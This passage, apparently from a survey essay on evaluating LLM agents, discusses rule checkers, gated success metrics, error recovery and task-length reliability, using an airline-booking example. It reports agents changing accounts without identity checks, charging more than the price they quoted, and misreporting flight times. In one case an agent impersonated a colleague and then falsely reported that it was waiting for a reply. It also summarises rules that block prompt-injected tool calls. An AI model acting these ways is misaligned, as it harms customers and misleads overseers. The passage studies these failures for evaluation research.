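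This logic orders events but doesn't measure the time between them, so "confirm within two minutes" needs metric temporal logic, which *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes as temporal logic with explicit time bounds. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that a simple true-or-false version can't directly state a limit on an error rate over a moving window, because it has no arithmetic. Elkoussy and Perez add that their rules can't express requirements on several runs at once, such as "two customers with the same request go through the same checks." A limit on how far runs may diverge is therefore not a rule in this sense.

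### Scoring the distance from a violation

Control engineers often replace the true-or-false verdict with a number, a method called *quantitative semantics*. For a limit $x \le c$, the score is $c - x$. "Always" takes the lowest score over the steps, "eventually" takes the highest, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive score means the run kept the rule, and a negative score means it broke the rule. One rule in the paper by Xiao and colleagues limits refunds to $42. A $50 refund would score −8 and a $40 refund would score 2, although their checker records only whether the rule holds.

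An agent rule allows such a score if it limits a quantity, such as money, time, message length or the number of tokens. Limits on counts also allow one, but it may tell us little more than pass or fail. For example, the limit of one fee scores 0 in every good run and −1 after a second payment. Rules about order, permission and exact matches have no natural distance. A run with four steps between the identity check and the change is no safer than a run with three. Subtracting dates may not help either, because for a customer who must travel on 13 June, a ticket for the 14th may be as useless as one for the 20th.

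Even a good numerical score is less informative for an agent than for a machine. If a boiler stays 3 degrees below its limit and a disturbance can raise the temperature by at most 2, the engineer knows that the rule will hold. Nobody has a similar bound on how much rewording a message can change the size of a refund. For agents, the score measures how serious a violation is, but not how much perturbation the agent can withstand.

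Elkoussy and Perez use a different grade, the weighted share of rules that a run keeps:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

This method works for any mixture of rules and has also been used as a reward in training. But it measures only how many rules a run broke, not how close the run came to breaking the others, and someone has to choose the weights.

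### Checking agents against rules

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) and *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) test language-model agents against explicit rules, as do the studies by Xiao and colleagues and by Elkoussy and Perez. The table shows how each study obtained its rules and who applied them.

| Work | What the rules cover | Source of the rules | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Order, arguments and number of tool calls | A language model drafts them from policy documents and people inspect them | Program |
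| Sharma and colleagues | Replies, order of actions, arguments, expected plan | A language model extracts them from the agent's instructions | Language model |
| Elkoussy and Perez | Branches, order, arguments and number of tool calls | A program derives them from a correct run of each task | Program |
| Flynt | Which evidence the agent may use and must look up | Software drafts them from an observed run and a person corrects them | Program |

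Sharma and colleagues examined 424 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on τ²-bench. For one airline task, they extracted 68 rules on replies and 36 on the order of actions. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

Many of these violations were minor. In 449 of 723 recorded instances, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. Others were serious, including seven instances in which o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer, as in run C. Neither of the other models did this.

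Xiao and colleagues found the same formatting habit using a program instead of a language-model judge. They checked 4,464 runs on τ²-bench against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25 to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. When they also required that no attempt break a rule, this fell to 0% in all three domains.

But 97 to 99% of Claude's successful runs broke the formatting rule against combining text with a tool call, and without that rule the figures rise to 59%, 26% and 19%. In the best domain, that rule explains almost the whole drop. A count of broken rules is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rules were broken.

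Elkoussy and Perez found that a model can do well on either correct answers or rule compliance and worse on the other. They gave seven models tasks built from artificial arithmetic tools, so that a program could check every answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score (0.87 against DeepSeek's 0.74) but answered correctly only 43% of the time.

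Flynt's evidence comes from case studies and is harder to generalise. In one case, two language-model judges gave an answer at least 0.85, but the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. The rule checker gave the answer 0.

### Enforcing the rules during a run

Testers can't try every perturbation, so tests alone can't establish that an agent keeps a rule under all of them. A program that checks each tool call before it runs can give a stronger guarantee for safety rules, because it can block the first call that would break one. It can't do the same for liveness, since blocking calls doesn't make the agent do anything useful. The program must also be able to check the rules during the run. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, rules may refer only to the outputs of past tool calls.

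Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of enforcement on SOPBench, which contains customer-service tasks with explicit procedures in seven domains, such as banking and hotels. Some requests are permitted and others are forbidden. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per domain.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
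| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Rule checker | 90% | 98% |

When a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, served as the agent, the rule checker still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%. The program guarantees the safety rules whatever the model does, but completing permitted tasks still depends on the model.

The 98% probably overstates how well the rules work. They came from the benchmark's structured procedures, while a real airline's policy is prose. In recordings of earlier runs by the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rules caught only 55% of violations, so the live result may depend on the choice of tasks.

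These experiments mostly measured rule-keeping under ordinary variation, without deliberate perturbations. One exception used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return. Xiao and colleagues' rule blocked a consequential call if its target came from a tool reply and was neither in the user's request nor among the task's legitimate targets. On recorded GPT-4o runs, the rule reduced the main attack's success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, but caused one ordinary task to fail.

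Across 22 models and several attacks, the attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so rules on tool calls could not have caught them.

### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Rules on tool calls also miss what the agent tells the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, propose Procedure-Aware Evaluation to cover both. They divide an agent's actions into *reads*, which retrieve information, *writes*, which change records, and *communications*, which are messages to the user. They then require these actions to agree with each other and with the written policy. In the airline example, their four *integrity conditions* work as follows:

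- *Policy compliance*: the agent's actions follow the rules, so it verifies the customer before it changes the booking.
- *Policy faithfulness*: what the agent says about the rules is true, so it doesn't invent a free-change period.
- *Execution consistency*: the agent's claims match its actions, so "I've changed your flight" follows an actual change.
- *Data faithfulness*: the facts in its messages come from earlier tool replies, so the departure time it quotes is the one that the flight search returned.

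Each condition scores 1 if the whole run satisfies it and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues add two conditions on the quality of the interaction: the agent must respect the user's stated wishes, and it must answer direct questions or explain why it can't. A run counts as a *gated* success only if the benchmark's outcome check passes and all six conditions hold. They call a run that passes the outcome check but breaks a condition a *corrupt success*.

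They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 as the simulated customer. The share of corrupt successes in the table is the difference between the two success rates, divided by the ordinary rate.

| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
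| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes break a condition, and the chance of four clean successes in a row is between 2% and 24%. The gate also changes the models' ranking. In retail, Mistral has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a much lower gated success rate.

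Three runs had perfect outcome scores despite errors that a comparison of databases can't detect. Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got his consent and then charged him $209. Kimi booked the right flight but said it left at 5 p.m., when the tool reply gave 11 p.m. GPT-5 read in a customer's record that she was a regular member, but passed her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member, as she had claimed.

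### Relying on a judge

These figures depend on GPT-5, which judged all six conditions from the policy, the task's expected result and the full transcript. GPT-5 was also one of the three agents and scored best. Flynt cites evidence that language-model judges favour their own output, so this arrangement deserves some suspicion.

Cao and colleagues tested the judge in several ways. When it reported a disallowed action, they compared the agent's actions with those the task required and found an extra action in 155 of 171 cases. They read 150 of its other assessments and agreed with 134. They also reviewed all 131 airline successes that the judge marked as corrupt and confirmed 124 (30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral). In one of the errors, the judge misread an explicit refusal as an approval.

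The review makes it unlikely that the high rates in the airline domain are mostly false alarms. Removing the unconfirmed cases would lower GPT-5's corrupt share from 27% to about 25% and Mistral's from 78% to about 74%. But the review covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge accepted about 88 of GPT-5's successes across the 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. If it was lenient towards GPT-5, the violations it missed would be among those 88. The review didn't cover retail.

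The gate is also strict in ways that the confirmation rate doesn't show. Some violations weren't the agent's fault. In one GPT-5 run, the simulated customer approved a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Breaking a single condition, however minor, disqualifies a run. Kimi failed one run because it said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and didn't mention an exception for cabin upgrades. That violation counts as much as Mistral's unexpected $209 charge. Cao and colleagues suggest that future work weight violations by risk.

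### Objections to rules

One objection is that no list of rules is complete. Xiao and colleagues' rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that contained a violation. Giving the checker perfect information about whether the forbidden action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They conclude that the remaining misses came from gaps in the rules. Cao and colleagues add that experts follow norms that nobody has written down.

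An incomplete list of rules is still useful because it mostly errs by missing bad runs, not by flagging good ones. If the rules are right, a run that breaks one is at fault. The SOPBench rules wrongly flagged under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models tested. A run that keeps every rule may still be bad, and so may a run with the right final booking. It makes sense to require both, as the gated success rate does, and to read "acceptable" as "breaks no known rule".

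Sharma and colleagues raise another objection themselves, which is that a rigid rule can fail an agent for sensible improvisation. Their agents sometimes did simple sums in a message when the instructions required a calculator tool, and the researchers ask whether that is a fault if the answer is right. They suggest that developers mark which instructions are mandatory and which are advisory.

The objection is strongest when the rules come from one good run or one predicted plan, because the rules then amount to a reference run. Sharma and colleagues marked down an agent for not reloading a customer's records after two correct cancellations, because a plan generated by their language model included that step. They defend the step because tools can fail silently, but the airline's policy may not require it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 15% on order has a similar problem. Elkoussy and Perez report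 that models often issued calls together when the correct run made them one at a time, which can break an order rule without making the answer wrong.

Rules that state only what must hold avoid most of this difficulty. Flynt's rules list the evidence an agent must check without fixing the path it takes. In the airline example, suppose the agent must look up flights before it quotes the fee, quote the fee before it gets consent, have consent and a verified identity before it makes the change, and confirm afterwards. Four orders of the six steps satisfy these rules, including those of the reference run and run B, whereas requiring a match with the reference run would allow only one.

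A check of the final state can fail a run that a rule would pass. In the GPT-5 run that ended too early, the agent had refused a forbidden cancellation and offered the customer a separate new booking. The policy allowed the new booking, and so did the task's written rules, which prohibited cancelling or changing the old reservation. But the run would have failed the database comparison if the booking had gone through.

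Finally, someone has to write the rules. Language models can help, and Sharma and colleagues needed only about five model calls to extract the rules from one set of instructions. But their checks of the extracted rules were small. Of ten sampled rules, nine fully matched the instructions and one left out a condition. The same directive can also end up in two lists, so one mistake counts against the agent twice.

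Xiao and colleagues translate each drafted rule back into ordinary language for a person to review, and their software checks for rules that can't all hold at once. Neither step can establish whether a rule is wise, and Elkoussy and Perez point out that an agent that follows a harmful procedure perfectly gets a high score.

Writing the rules takes less work than it first appears, because one set covers every task in a domain, while an outcome test needs a target for each task. Companies also already have written policies. Deciding what counts as an event is often harder. "Get consent before the change" is easy to write as a formula, but a program that looks for the word "yes" will miss a customer who replies "go ahead", and a language model that reads the reply can also make mistakes.

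### The five booking runs

The table checks the airline runs against the three rules and a fourth, which requires every booking change to match the request, $\mathsf{G}\,(\text{change} \rightarrow \text{new date is 13 June})$.

| Run | Identity check before change | Fee paid once | Seat on 13 June at the end | Every change matches the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
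| B | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| C | Broken at step 4 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| D | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken at step 5 |
| E | Kept | Kept | Broken at the end | Broken at step 5 |

Under the order rule alone, only run C fails. Adding the rules on the fee and the final seat makes run E fail too, and adding the rule on every change makes run D fail as well. If the five runs were equally likely, that last rule would lower the share of acceptable runs from 60% to 40%. With equal weights for all four rules, Elkoussy and Perez's score would be 0.75 for runs C and D and 0.5 for run E.

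The fourth rule is a safety rule, so a checker could block the wrong call in runs D and E before it reached the booking system. In a test, the tester knows the right date is 13 June, but in live service the customer has only asked to fly "a day later", so the checker would have to use whatever date the customer agreed to. If the agent offered the 14th by mistake and the customer said yes without noticing, the change would satisfy the rule but the booking would still be wrong.

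## Do small errors grow or get corrected?

The definitions disagree about run D, in which the agent books the wrong date and then corrects it. How much that matters depends on how often agents repair their mistakes. If one wrong step ruins a run, the product bound applies, and the tolerable error rate shrinks as runs get longer. If agents usually repair their mistakes, a standard that fails a run at its first wrong step rejects systems that serve customers well. Ross and colleagues' bounds allow for both cases, so finding out which one holds requires measurements.

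### Three models of error

Suppose an agent makes an error at 3% of steps when it has made no earlier mistakes. How it performs on longer runs depends on how an error affects later steps.

If an agent has an independent 3% chance of error at each step and any error fails the run, it completes 54% of 20-step runs (0.97 to the 20th power) and 30% of 40-step runs. The hazard stays at 3%, so a run that has survived 20 steps is as likely to fail at its next step as a new run is at its first.

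Errors may also make further errors more likely. Suppose the error rate is 40% right after a wrong step and returns to 3% after a correct one. The share of 20-step runs without any error is still 54%, because the error rate is the same until the first error. The pass rate changes when the standard allows an error. If the airline accepts one wrong step and fails a run at the second, the hazard is zero before the first error, 40% at the next step and 3% after that. The agent then passes 76% of runs, compared with 88% if its errors were independent.

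A third model adds recovery. At each moment a run is *clean*, *contaminated* (it contains an error that the agent can still repair) or *failed* (nobody can repair the damage). Let $c_t$ and $d_t$ be the probabilities that a run is clean or contaminated after $t$ steps. Then

$$c_{t+1}=(1-e)\,c_t+r\,d_t,\qquad d_{t+1}=e\,c_t+(1-r-f)\,d_t,$$

where $e$ is the chance of an error in a clean run, $r$ the chance that the agent repairs a contaminated run at the next step, and $f$ the chance that the damage becomes permanent. Run D becomes contaminated at step 5 and clean again at step 6, whereas run E ends while it is contaminated.

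With $e = 0.03$, $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, 87% of runs are clean after 20 steps and 79% after 40. Without recovery ($r = 0$), the figures fall to 54% and 30%. The agent repairs five errors for each one that becomes permanent, so the long-run loss per step is about $e\,f/(r+f)$, or 0.5% instead of 3%. To keep 90% of 20-step runs clean, the agent can make errors at about 2.3% of steps, more than four times the rate the product bound allows. Success still declines as runs get longer, because every step carries a small chance of an error that becomes permanent.

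### What follows a wrong step

The most direct measurements come from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 runs by agents built on several companies' models: 1,851 on computer-use tasks in a terminal (averaging 33 steps), 565 on software repairs (28 steps) and 102 on biological data analysis (10 steps). Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The software and computer-use runs also have a correct-or-wrong label for every step.

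| Domain | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

These figures imply fairly short bursts of errors rather than a runaway process. If the chance of an error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a burst would last 1.7 steps on average in software and 2.4 in computer use. About 5% of software steps and 11% of computer-use steps would be wrong.

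Agents still failed in 69.5% of the runs where they made a mistake. Rahman and colleagues also found that 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step labelled correct. An agent can therefore return to reasonable steps without repairing the damage. Similarly, in Dongre and colleagues' work, divergence could level off while the replies stayed mediocre.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking a question, but the agent had asked the wrong person.

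How often agents recover depends heavily on the domain. Rahman and colleagues found that after a mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of computer-use runs. The overall failure rate of 69.5% therefore mostly reflects the terminal tasks that dominate the sample. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between domains to feedback. A failing test reveals an error in code even when the agent's own reasoning has missed it, and the reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases. In the airline example, the booking tool's reply gives this kind of feedback, and the agent in run D used it, but a wrong statement about the refund rules would produce no error message.

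These recovery rates need some caution. Rahman and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it eventually solves the task, so the rates depend on task difficulty as well as the agent's skill at repairing mistakes. By their definition, an error must lead away from every path that could still solve the task. Read literally, that would rule out recovery, so the annotators must have applied it less strictly. The rates also leave out about 43% of failed runs, in which problems built up without one decisive mistake. The researchers call the recovery results directional and the comparison between domains preliminary.

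Wang, Wen and colleagues studied how errors persist by having Claude follow a written protocol to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

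We can learn almost nothing from that last result about how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs. When an agent notices a mistake and fixes it, the run usually succeeds and is left out. The study is more useful for understanding what a repair would need. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

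### Clustering without causation

Hard tasks can produce clusters of errors even if no error affects any later step. Suppose 92% of runs are on easy tasks, where the agent errs at 1% of steps, and 8% are on hard tasks, where it errs at 50%. Suppose also that errors within each run are independent.

A wrong step is then a strong sign that the task is hard, because 81% of all wrong steps come from the hard runs. The next step is wrong 41% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% of the time after a correct one. These figures nearly match those for software repair, even though no error in this example harms the steps that follow.

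Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and it's unusual for half the steps in a run to be wrong. But the example shows that we can't tell from clustering alone whether earlier errors cause later ones or the task causes both. The comparison pools many tasks and models, so some of the clustering almost certainly comes from differences between them. Comparing steps within repeated runs of one task by one agent would remove much of this effect, but not all of it, because one run may reach a harder part of the task than another.

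Judging each error separately doesn't settle the matter either. Rahman and colleagues used language models to classify errors as fresh or inherited from an earlier mistake. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, as expected if errors accumulate. Two judges agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they could see only which error came first, not what would have happened without it.

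Run length has a related problem, because errors make runs longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. If a tester finds more errors in longer runs, the reason may only be that agents take many steps on tasks that go badly. A safer comparison uses a measure of task length that doesn't depend on the agent.

### Success on longer tasks

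*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) grouped 396 tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times under each of two agent designs, for 23,392 runs in total. The table gives the results for the simpler design. Its last three columns show partial credit, the weighted share of a task's parts that the agents completed.

| Human time | Mean success | Software | Web research | Documents |
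|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. If a long task amounts to four short ones, independent errors would give Qwen3 30B a 33.0% success rate on long tasks (0.758 to the fourth power), but it succeeded at 22.2%. Mistral Nemo would succeed at 28.6% of medium tasks, which they treat as two short ones, but it succeeded at 12.1%.

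In their full results, however, eight of the ten models, including Mistral Nemo, did better on the 30-to-120-minute tasks than independent errors predict under the same fourth-power rule. Four is also too low a multiplier, since a task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of at most five. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, the ten models would average at most 36% on the 30-to-120-minute tasks. They averaged 50.5%, and did no worse on tasks of two hours or more.

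Khanal and colleagues also cite early failures as a sign that errors lead to more errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent completed any part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But few earlier errors could have caused a failure in the first part of a task, so the increase is better evidence that the longest tasks were harder from the start.

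Human time is also a weak measure of an agent's workload. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. This difference may explain why partial credit hardly changed on document tasks but fell by half on software tasks.

Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and argue that this would raise success towards the short-task rate. But every segment has to succeed. DeepSeek V3 succeeded at 92.9% of the shortest tasks, so if the segments are independent, it would complete four in a row 74% of the time, which is lower than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks in one go. Splitting helps if a fresh start removes earlier errors from the history, or if the developer can check each segment and retry the ones that fail.

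Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, controlled task length more directly. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so wasted steps don't make a task longer. To lengthen a task, they inserted steps that no solution can skip or combined several tasks into one. Each length level contained the previous level's tasks plus longer ones. They collected more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

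Success declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply. It collapsed after very few extensions on web tasks and fell steeply from the beginning on robot tasks, but declined later on operating-system and database tasks. A rising hazard would produce a slow decline followed by a collapse, as in the model where the airline forgives one error. But the horizontal axis counts subtasks, and one extra subtask can add several actions. The longer tasks also required more planning and more facts to remember, so each step may have been harder.

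A cleaner check would be to combine several tasks in one run. If an agent completes each of three tasks 80% of the time when they are run separately, it should complete all three in a combined run about 51% of the time, assuming the outcomes are independent. A much lower rate would mean that the tasks interfere with one another when they share a history.

HORIZON and *Beyond pass@1* found different shapes, a collapse in one and a flattening in the other, but they also measured length differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, regardless of which system attempts it. The survey lists whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks as an open problem.

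### Constant hazard and METR's time horizons

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest such theory. He used data on research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR rates each task by the time it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half of the time. In Ord's model, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If $H$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of $t$ minutes is

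$$S(t)=2^{-t/H}.$$

The horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Ord found that this pattern fitted the data well.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 provides a simple test of whether hazard is constant. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 50% horizon at about 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Under constant hazard with a half-life of 289 minutes, the agent should succeed at 94% of 27-minute tasks, since $2^{-27/289} \approx 0.94$, and its success rate should not fall to 80% until tasks reach about 93 minutes. Its 20% failure rate on 27-minute tasks is roughly three times the 6% expected under constant hazard.

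A small change to the formula lets the hazard vary:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/H)^{\kappa}}.$$

The hazard is constant when $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as tasks get longer when $\kappa$ is below 1. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 give a $\kappa$ of about 0.48, so the hazard per minute at 289 minutes is less than a third of the hazard at 27 minutes. For an eight-hour task, this curve predicts 41% success, compared with 32% under constant hazard.

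Ord has since abandoned his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he responds to another researcher's new analysis of the data and concludes that the hazard falls systematically. Agents therefore do worse than his original model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones. The figures for Opus 4.5 show the worse performance on shorter tasks.

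The test is limited because METR estimates the 27- and 289-minute horizons from a curve instead of counting successes at exactly those lengths. The curve is S-shaped and fitted to success against the logarithm of task length. It could have come close to constant hazard by falling more steeply, so the choice of curve doesn't explain the mismatch by itself. But the upper part of the curve is based on few tasks. According to METR (2026), only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite took eight hours or more, compared with 31 of 228 in the updated suite.

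A falling hazard across tasks also doesn't imply that an agent becomes safer as it works. METR's data compare short tasks with long ones, not the early and late parts of a single run. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 1% per step and the other half 10%. The agent completes 47% of 20-step runs and 34% of 40-step runs, whereas a constant hazard that matched the 20-step result would predict 22% for the 40-step runs. The average hazard falls because the hard runs tend to fail early, even though the hazard within each run stays constant.

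The hazard may also fall within individual runs, for example if the greatest risk is misunderstanding the request at the beginning. A tester should then concentrate on the opening steps. If the hazard falls because some tasks are harder than others, the tester should instead find out which tasks are hard. Neither explanation requires the agent to correct its mistakes, so a falling hazard alone is not evidence of recovery.

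### The same task in one turn or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) avoids most of the difficulty problem by giving models the same tasks in different forms. Laban and Hayashi took 600 instructions from existing tests of skills such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. One arithmetic problem became five messages: how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, who he is playing against, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

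Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on instructions given in three formats: the original instruction, all its pieces at once as a bullet list, and one piece per turn from a simulated user. They ran ten conversations for each instruction and format, more than 200,000 in all. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived gradually. With the bullet list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

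They then measured lost ability and added variance separately. They called a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction its *aptitude*, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles its *unreliability*. In conversation, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, the best and worst conversations about the same instruction scored 50 points apart.

This split is imprecise because four of the six kinds of task are scored as right or wrong. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 95% to 60%, its best attempts still score 100 and its worst now score 0. The whole drop then appears as unreliability, although the model has become less able to solve the problem. The figures do show that most problems remained solvable in conversation, but models mostly lost the ability to solve them every time.

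The losses didn't grow much with each turn. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into one to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models did worse with just two pieces than with one, and further splitting made little difference. That fits an early mistake that persists better than small ones that steadily accumulate. They also found that models often proposed a complete answer before they had all the information, and then relied on it too much.

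One variant tests whether the conversation history itself does harm. At the end of the gradual conversation, the user repeated all the information in a single message. The model then had everything in the bullet list, and any correct earlier attempt also counted, so it should have done at least as well as with the bullet list if the history were harmless. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 with the bullet list, and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5, compared with 84.4. Repeating the information recovered about half of the loss, and something in the earlier conversation must account for the rest.

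This is the best evidence here that errors persist because of the history and not only because the task is hard. It doesn't show which part of the history is responsible, since the conversation contains wrong answers, long replies and incomplete requests. Small variations also grew into large ones. Setting randomness to its minimum cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points in single-turn tests. In gradual conversations, unreliability stayed at around 30 points, even when the simulated user's randomness was also set to its minimum.

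The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest, so the effect may differ in size for current systems. The simulated user never misled the model and always supplied everything it needed by the end. Real conversations are less orderly, and Laban and Hayashi expect larger losses in them.

### Inserting one error

To find out whether one error causes others, a tester has to add an error to a run that is otherwise the same. In the airline example, the tester could pause the reference run just before step 5 and make copies of the history and the database. In one set of copies, the agent continues normally. In the other, the tester replaces the correct booking call with a change to 14 June and lets the agent continue. The task, the customer and the first four steps are identical, so task difficulty can't explain a difference in what follows.

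The tester should measure how often the agent repairs the inserted error, which estimates the recovery rate in the third model. If 60 out of 100 altered copies end with the seat on 13 June, the recovery rate is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. The tester should also check whether the agent makes new errors, such as a second payment or a false statement about the rules, more often than in the unaltered copies. These measurements should be separate because an agent could leave the date wrong and do everything else correctly, or repair the date and then charge the customer twice.

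It also matters where the tester puts the error. The tester could put it only in the history, with a message that quotes the fee for the wrong date, and leave the booking unchanged. Or the booking could be wrong while the history shows it as correct, because a tool returned a false confirmation. An agent may easily correct a date that the customer can see, but it has nothing to react to if the tool's output and its own message both give the wrong date.

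The inserted error should be one that the same agent has made in another run. An invented mistake may be easier to notice because it doesn't fit the agent's earlier reasoning. The tester should also include hard tasks, because agents make most of their errors on those and a recovery rate measured only on simple booking changes would probably be too optimistic.

Two of the experiments above come close to this design. Xu and colleagues inserted false information into otherwise unchanged tasks, but the agent didn't make those errors. Laban and Hayashi's repeated-information test does include the model's own mistakes, but they occurred at different points and in different numbers. Inserting one chosen mistake at a fixed step would combine the advantages of both.

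## Does checking the final outcome solve the problem of judging correctness?

To measure how often agents repair their mistakes, testers first have to decide which runs ended well. For the airline, a short program can do this by checking one booking and one payment. If this worked for agent tasks in general, testers could stop judging conversations, and the oracle problem would be mostly solved.

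### Many conversations, one final state

Conversations are hard to judge because so many of them are good. Suppose the agent can word each of its three messages (the fee, the request for consent and the confirmation) in 1,000 acceptable ways. The six steps also have four acceptable orders, so the booking change has four billion good transcripts. Nobody can list them, and no simple program can recognise them all. But they all leave the airline's records in the same state, with a seat on 13 June and one payment of $50, and a program can compare that state with a target almost instantly.

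Checking the final outcome suits robustness tests particularly well because a perturbation, by definition, doesn't change what counts as success. A tester can write the target once and reuse it for every rewording, tool fault and change of format.

Some evidence supports judging a run by the final state of its environment. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined runs on τ-bench and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and separated actions that change the environment from those that only read it. On τ-bench, each additional departure in an action that changes the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks. For an agent that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time, a 92% cut in the odds lowers its success rate to about 24%. But the result is partly built into the benchmark, because τ-bench scores a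 run mainly by its final database, which read-only actions can't change directly.

Comparing two databases also always gives an answer, whereas no algorithm can decide for every transducer whether it is $K$-robust. But each comparison covers only one run. Whether the agent reaches the right state after every permitted perturbation is a reachability question, and Akintunde and colleagues proved that such questions are undecidable once the environment can respond in more than one way. A tester can check the outcome of each collected run, but still has to estimate correctness on the other runs from that sample.

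### When the final state is enough

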